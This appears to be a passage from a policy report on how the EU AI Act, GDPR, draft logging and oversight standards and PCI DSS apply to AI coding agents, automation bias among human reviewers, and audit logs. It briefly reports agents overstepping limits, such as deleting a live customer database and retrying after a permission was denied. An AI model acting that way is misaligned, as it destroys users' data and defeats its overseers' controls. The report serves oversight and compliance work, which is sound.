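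Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the existing governance rules in EU financial law, according to the copy of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

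Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless another law sets a different period. The vendor often holds an agent's logs, so they may not be under the deployer's control. A deployer that needs them should secure access in its contract.

Six months may also be too short, as it would have been for the January incident that Anthropic discovered in August.

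### Is a coding agent high-risk?

The newsletter agent is not high-risk, because Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, not maintaining a shop's website. None of the duties above would apply to the shop or its vendor. The agent can delete the whole customer database, but the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, not by how much damage they can do. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would still apply, since it treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. The shop might have to report the breach within 72 hours, which is hard without a log of what the agent deleted.

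Annex III includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that disconnects an electricity company's overloaded lines to prevent a fire would very probably qualify, but one that updates the company's billing website would not.

Many agents in operations will fall between those two. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. They exclude components used only for cybersecurity. An agent that restarts failed servers in a data centre keeps an important service running, but it may not directly protect infrastructure, people or property. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Commission has published draft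 guidelines on classification, which should help companies with such cases.

Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk becomes its provider. If the electricity company bought an ordinary coding agent and gave it the switching job, it would therefore have to meet the provider's duties, even though another firm designed the agent.

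Software that monitors the reviewers may be high-risk under the EU AI Act even when the agent they review isn't. Annex III covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, which could well include a model that scores developers from their approval records.

### Awareness of automation bias is not the same as less of it

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias but doesn't expressly require anyone to reduce it. Reviewers could remember a warning about the bias and still approve everything. Training about the bias had only a partial effect in the experiment by Skitka and co-workers. A deployer might also reduce the bias without raising awareness of it, for example by halving the reviewers' workload.

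Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat the duty as one of notification that a paragraph in the manual can meet. They reject that reading because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, which would mean little if nobody checked whether the warning worked. A provider could answer that the legislators wrote "remain aware" when they could have written "reduce". Laux and Ruschemeier accept that the weak wording may reflect unsettled research. Their reading fits the purpose of Article 14 better, but it relies heavily on the word "effective", and the Omnibus left the wording unchanged.

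The duty also falls only on providers, when it should arguably fall on deployers as well or instead. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but deployers have far more control over tiredness, workload and the working environment, which also contribute to automation bias. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "competence, training and support" it requires should include measures against it, which seems reasonable, though no court has settled the point.

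A provider that fears a fine also has a reason to make reviewers too suspicious, for instance by displaying doubts about every output. Carla, the invented reviewer who blocks half of an agent's acceptable requests, would look excellent to a regulator who worried only about over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier note that those false alarms would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions.

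Automation bias can affect whether the Act's oversight duties apply. A provider can exempt an Annex III system if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, for example because the system only prepares work for a person to assess. No authority checks this judgement before the system goes on sale. The provider of the electricity agent might claim this exemption by arguing that the agent only proposes which lines to disconnect. If the engineers accept every proposal without checking it, the agent decides in practice, but the rules meant to prevent that would not apply.

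Data protection law gives more weight to a system's actual influence on a decision. In its SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision when a lender relied on it decisively, even if a person at the lender could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. This could matter for an agent that refuses customers credit, but it would hardly affect one that edits code.

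### How could a company prove that its oversight works?

One bad approval can't prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that showing a bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and often an experiment, and that re-enacting a company's review process after an accident would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the records, including the warnings reviewers received and the time stamps on their decisions. But quick approvals are sometimes reasonable, so experts could easily disagree about how to interpret the time stamps.

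A court would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring, in which the provider of a recruitment system considers it unfair if women's selection rate is less than 80% of men's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The employer may still judge the result fair, and discrimination law may use another test. This is less of a problem with many agent actions; for example, nobody at the shop wanted the agent to delete live customer records.

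Planted errors would give a company much better evidence than time stamps. If its reviewers stopped only 14% of planted dangerous commands, the company would know that its oversight doesn't work well, whatever the cause. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator may find it easier to enforce that general duty than the specific one about bias.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) confirms that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to this requirement. Until better tests exist, companies will mostly have to document how they arrange oversight. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and how problems are escalated. These documents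 are useful in an emergency, but a company could have all of them and still employ reviewers who catch few errors.

### Standards for logs and oversight are still drafts

Technical standards are meant to fill in the details that the EU AI Act leaves open. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The EU has not yet cited the standards on logging and oversight.

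Two standards cover logging. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical basis, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in spring 2026. The German standards body DIN now lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and still lists its European version as a final draft. prEN 18229-1 went out for comment in May 2026. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page gives its planned publication date as 30 May 2027, about six months before the first of the Act's new deadlines.

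CEN's draft defines an event to include an expected change that did not happen. This is useful for agents because it could cover a missing approval or a test that never ran. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires companies to keep the logs until they can identify the harm and its cause. This is better than a fixed six-month period because it allows for problems that people discover late.

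The draft defines harm narrowly, though. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to injury or interfere with people's fundamental rights, so the loss of a shop's order history probably wouldn't count. For the purposes of Article 12, the draft defines traceability as being able to check from the logs that a system was working like the version on the market and within its intended purpose. The newsletter agent could pass that check, because it was doing the kind of job its vendor sold it for when it deleted the wrong rows.

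A separate European draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. DIN published it in August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. According to the contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. A duty to test would go well beyond the wording of Article 14 and some way towards what Laux and Ruschemeier want. But the two clauses together take up less than a page, so they can't describe a test in much detail. The draft also covers overloaded reviewers, how quickly a person must be able to react and, like the Act, the independence of reviewers in biometric identification.

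Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research, so that companies have to update their measures as the evidence changes. This could suit AI agents, since a result from 2024 may not hold for the agents of 2026. But it would also leave a small company unsure whether it complied, because researchers still disagree about basic questions such as the effect of time pressure. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest a checklist of causes and remedies as a cheaper alternative to testing every review process.

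The United States has no equivalent federal law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, started an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026 and requested comments on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies, though customers can require it in contracts.

### The second reviewer in payment security

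The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) already has a stricter rule about who may approve code. It binds companies that handle card data, mainly through their contracts with banks and card networks. Under version 4.0.1, published in 2024, if a company manually reviews its own software before release, the reviewer must be someone other than the author and must know how to write secure code, and management must approve the result. Companies may use automated code review instead, but an authorised person must still approve each change to a live system.

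The rule is an example of separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. It protects against mistakes and fraud. When an agent writes code, who can approve it depends on who counts as the author. If the agent does, the developer who started it can approve the code as an independent reviewer, but if the developer does, someone else has to approve it.

Treating the agent as the author would defeat the purpose of the rule. A dishonest developer could ask an agent for a function that rounds refunds down and sends the difference to an account they control, then approve the pull request alone. Before agents, the developer would have needed a colleague's approval. A second agent as reviewer would not help much if the same developer wrote its instructions.

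In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, only about a quarter of agents' merged pull requests involved anyone other than the person who started the agent. PCI DSS doesn't cover most of those projects, but a payments company with similar habits would need much more reviewing time to meet the stricter reading. It could start by reviewing code that moves money or changes permissions.

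A second reviewer protects better against fraud than against missed errors, since two-person crews did no better than individuals in an experiment by Skitka and colleagues. Each reviewer may assume the other has checked. Separate reviews, with neither person seeing the other's verdict until both have finished, should help but take more time.

Code review also can't catch an action that never appears in the code, such as the newsletter agent's delete command. Calling a colleague for every permission prompt would be impractical. Denying the agent access to the live database would be simpler, so that any deletion has to go through a script that a second person can review.

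### Which of the needed records do the rules cover?

PCI DSS has stricter rules on logs than the AI Act. It requires companies to keep logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available, and to use automated tools to review the logs of important systems every day. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems but sets no timetable for reviewing logs. A well-designed daily review might have caught the false police tip long before Anthropic did.

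The international draft on logging is the most detailed about failures. The German engineering association VDE summarises a late 2025 version in *EU AI Act* (2025). The table compares the draft with the AI Act and PCI DSS.

| Needed record | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Draft ISO/IEC 24970, as summarised by VDE | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact command and its target | Only if relevant to risks or monitoring | System context and component identifiers | Type of event and the data or system affected |
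| Failed attempts and retries | Only if relevant to risks or monitoring | Errors, retries, escalation and recovery | Success or failure of each event |
| Instructions, accepted plan and assumptions | Not listed | Not listed | Reason for each change and a description of it |
| Who approved the action | Listed only for biometric identification | User IDs where privacy permits | Documented approval of each change |
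| What the reviewer saw and opened | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| How long to keep the log | At least six months | Long term only where the law requires it | At least 12 months |

The draft international standard would have been useful in the disk-space case, because its list includes both the denied permission and the second attempt. It is less clear about approvals. Human oversight is one of its three triggers for logging, but VDE describes that trigger as interventions by users or operators. A person who stops an action has clearly intervened. If the software doesn't count a click on "allow" as an intervention, the log will show the actions people stopped but omit their approvals, including the careless ones an auditor most needs to find.

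*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody carries out, and these may leave no trace in a log of the system alone. That criticism fits most of the incidents and experiments involving agents. It is more debatable as a legal claim, because Article 12 requires logging only of events relevant to its three purposes. But if a system depends on human approval, its provider can hardly help a deployer monitor it without recording the approvals.

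None of the three sets of rules lists what the reviewer saw among the items to log. Suppose the electricity agent asks to disconnect a line, the prompt cuts off the part of the command that names a hospital, and the engineer approves it. The log could contain the full command, the engineer's name and the time of approval, so an investigator would reasonably conclude that the engineer had ignored the hospital.
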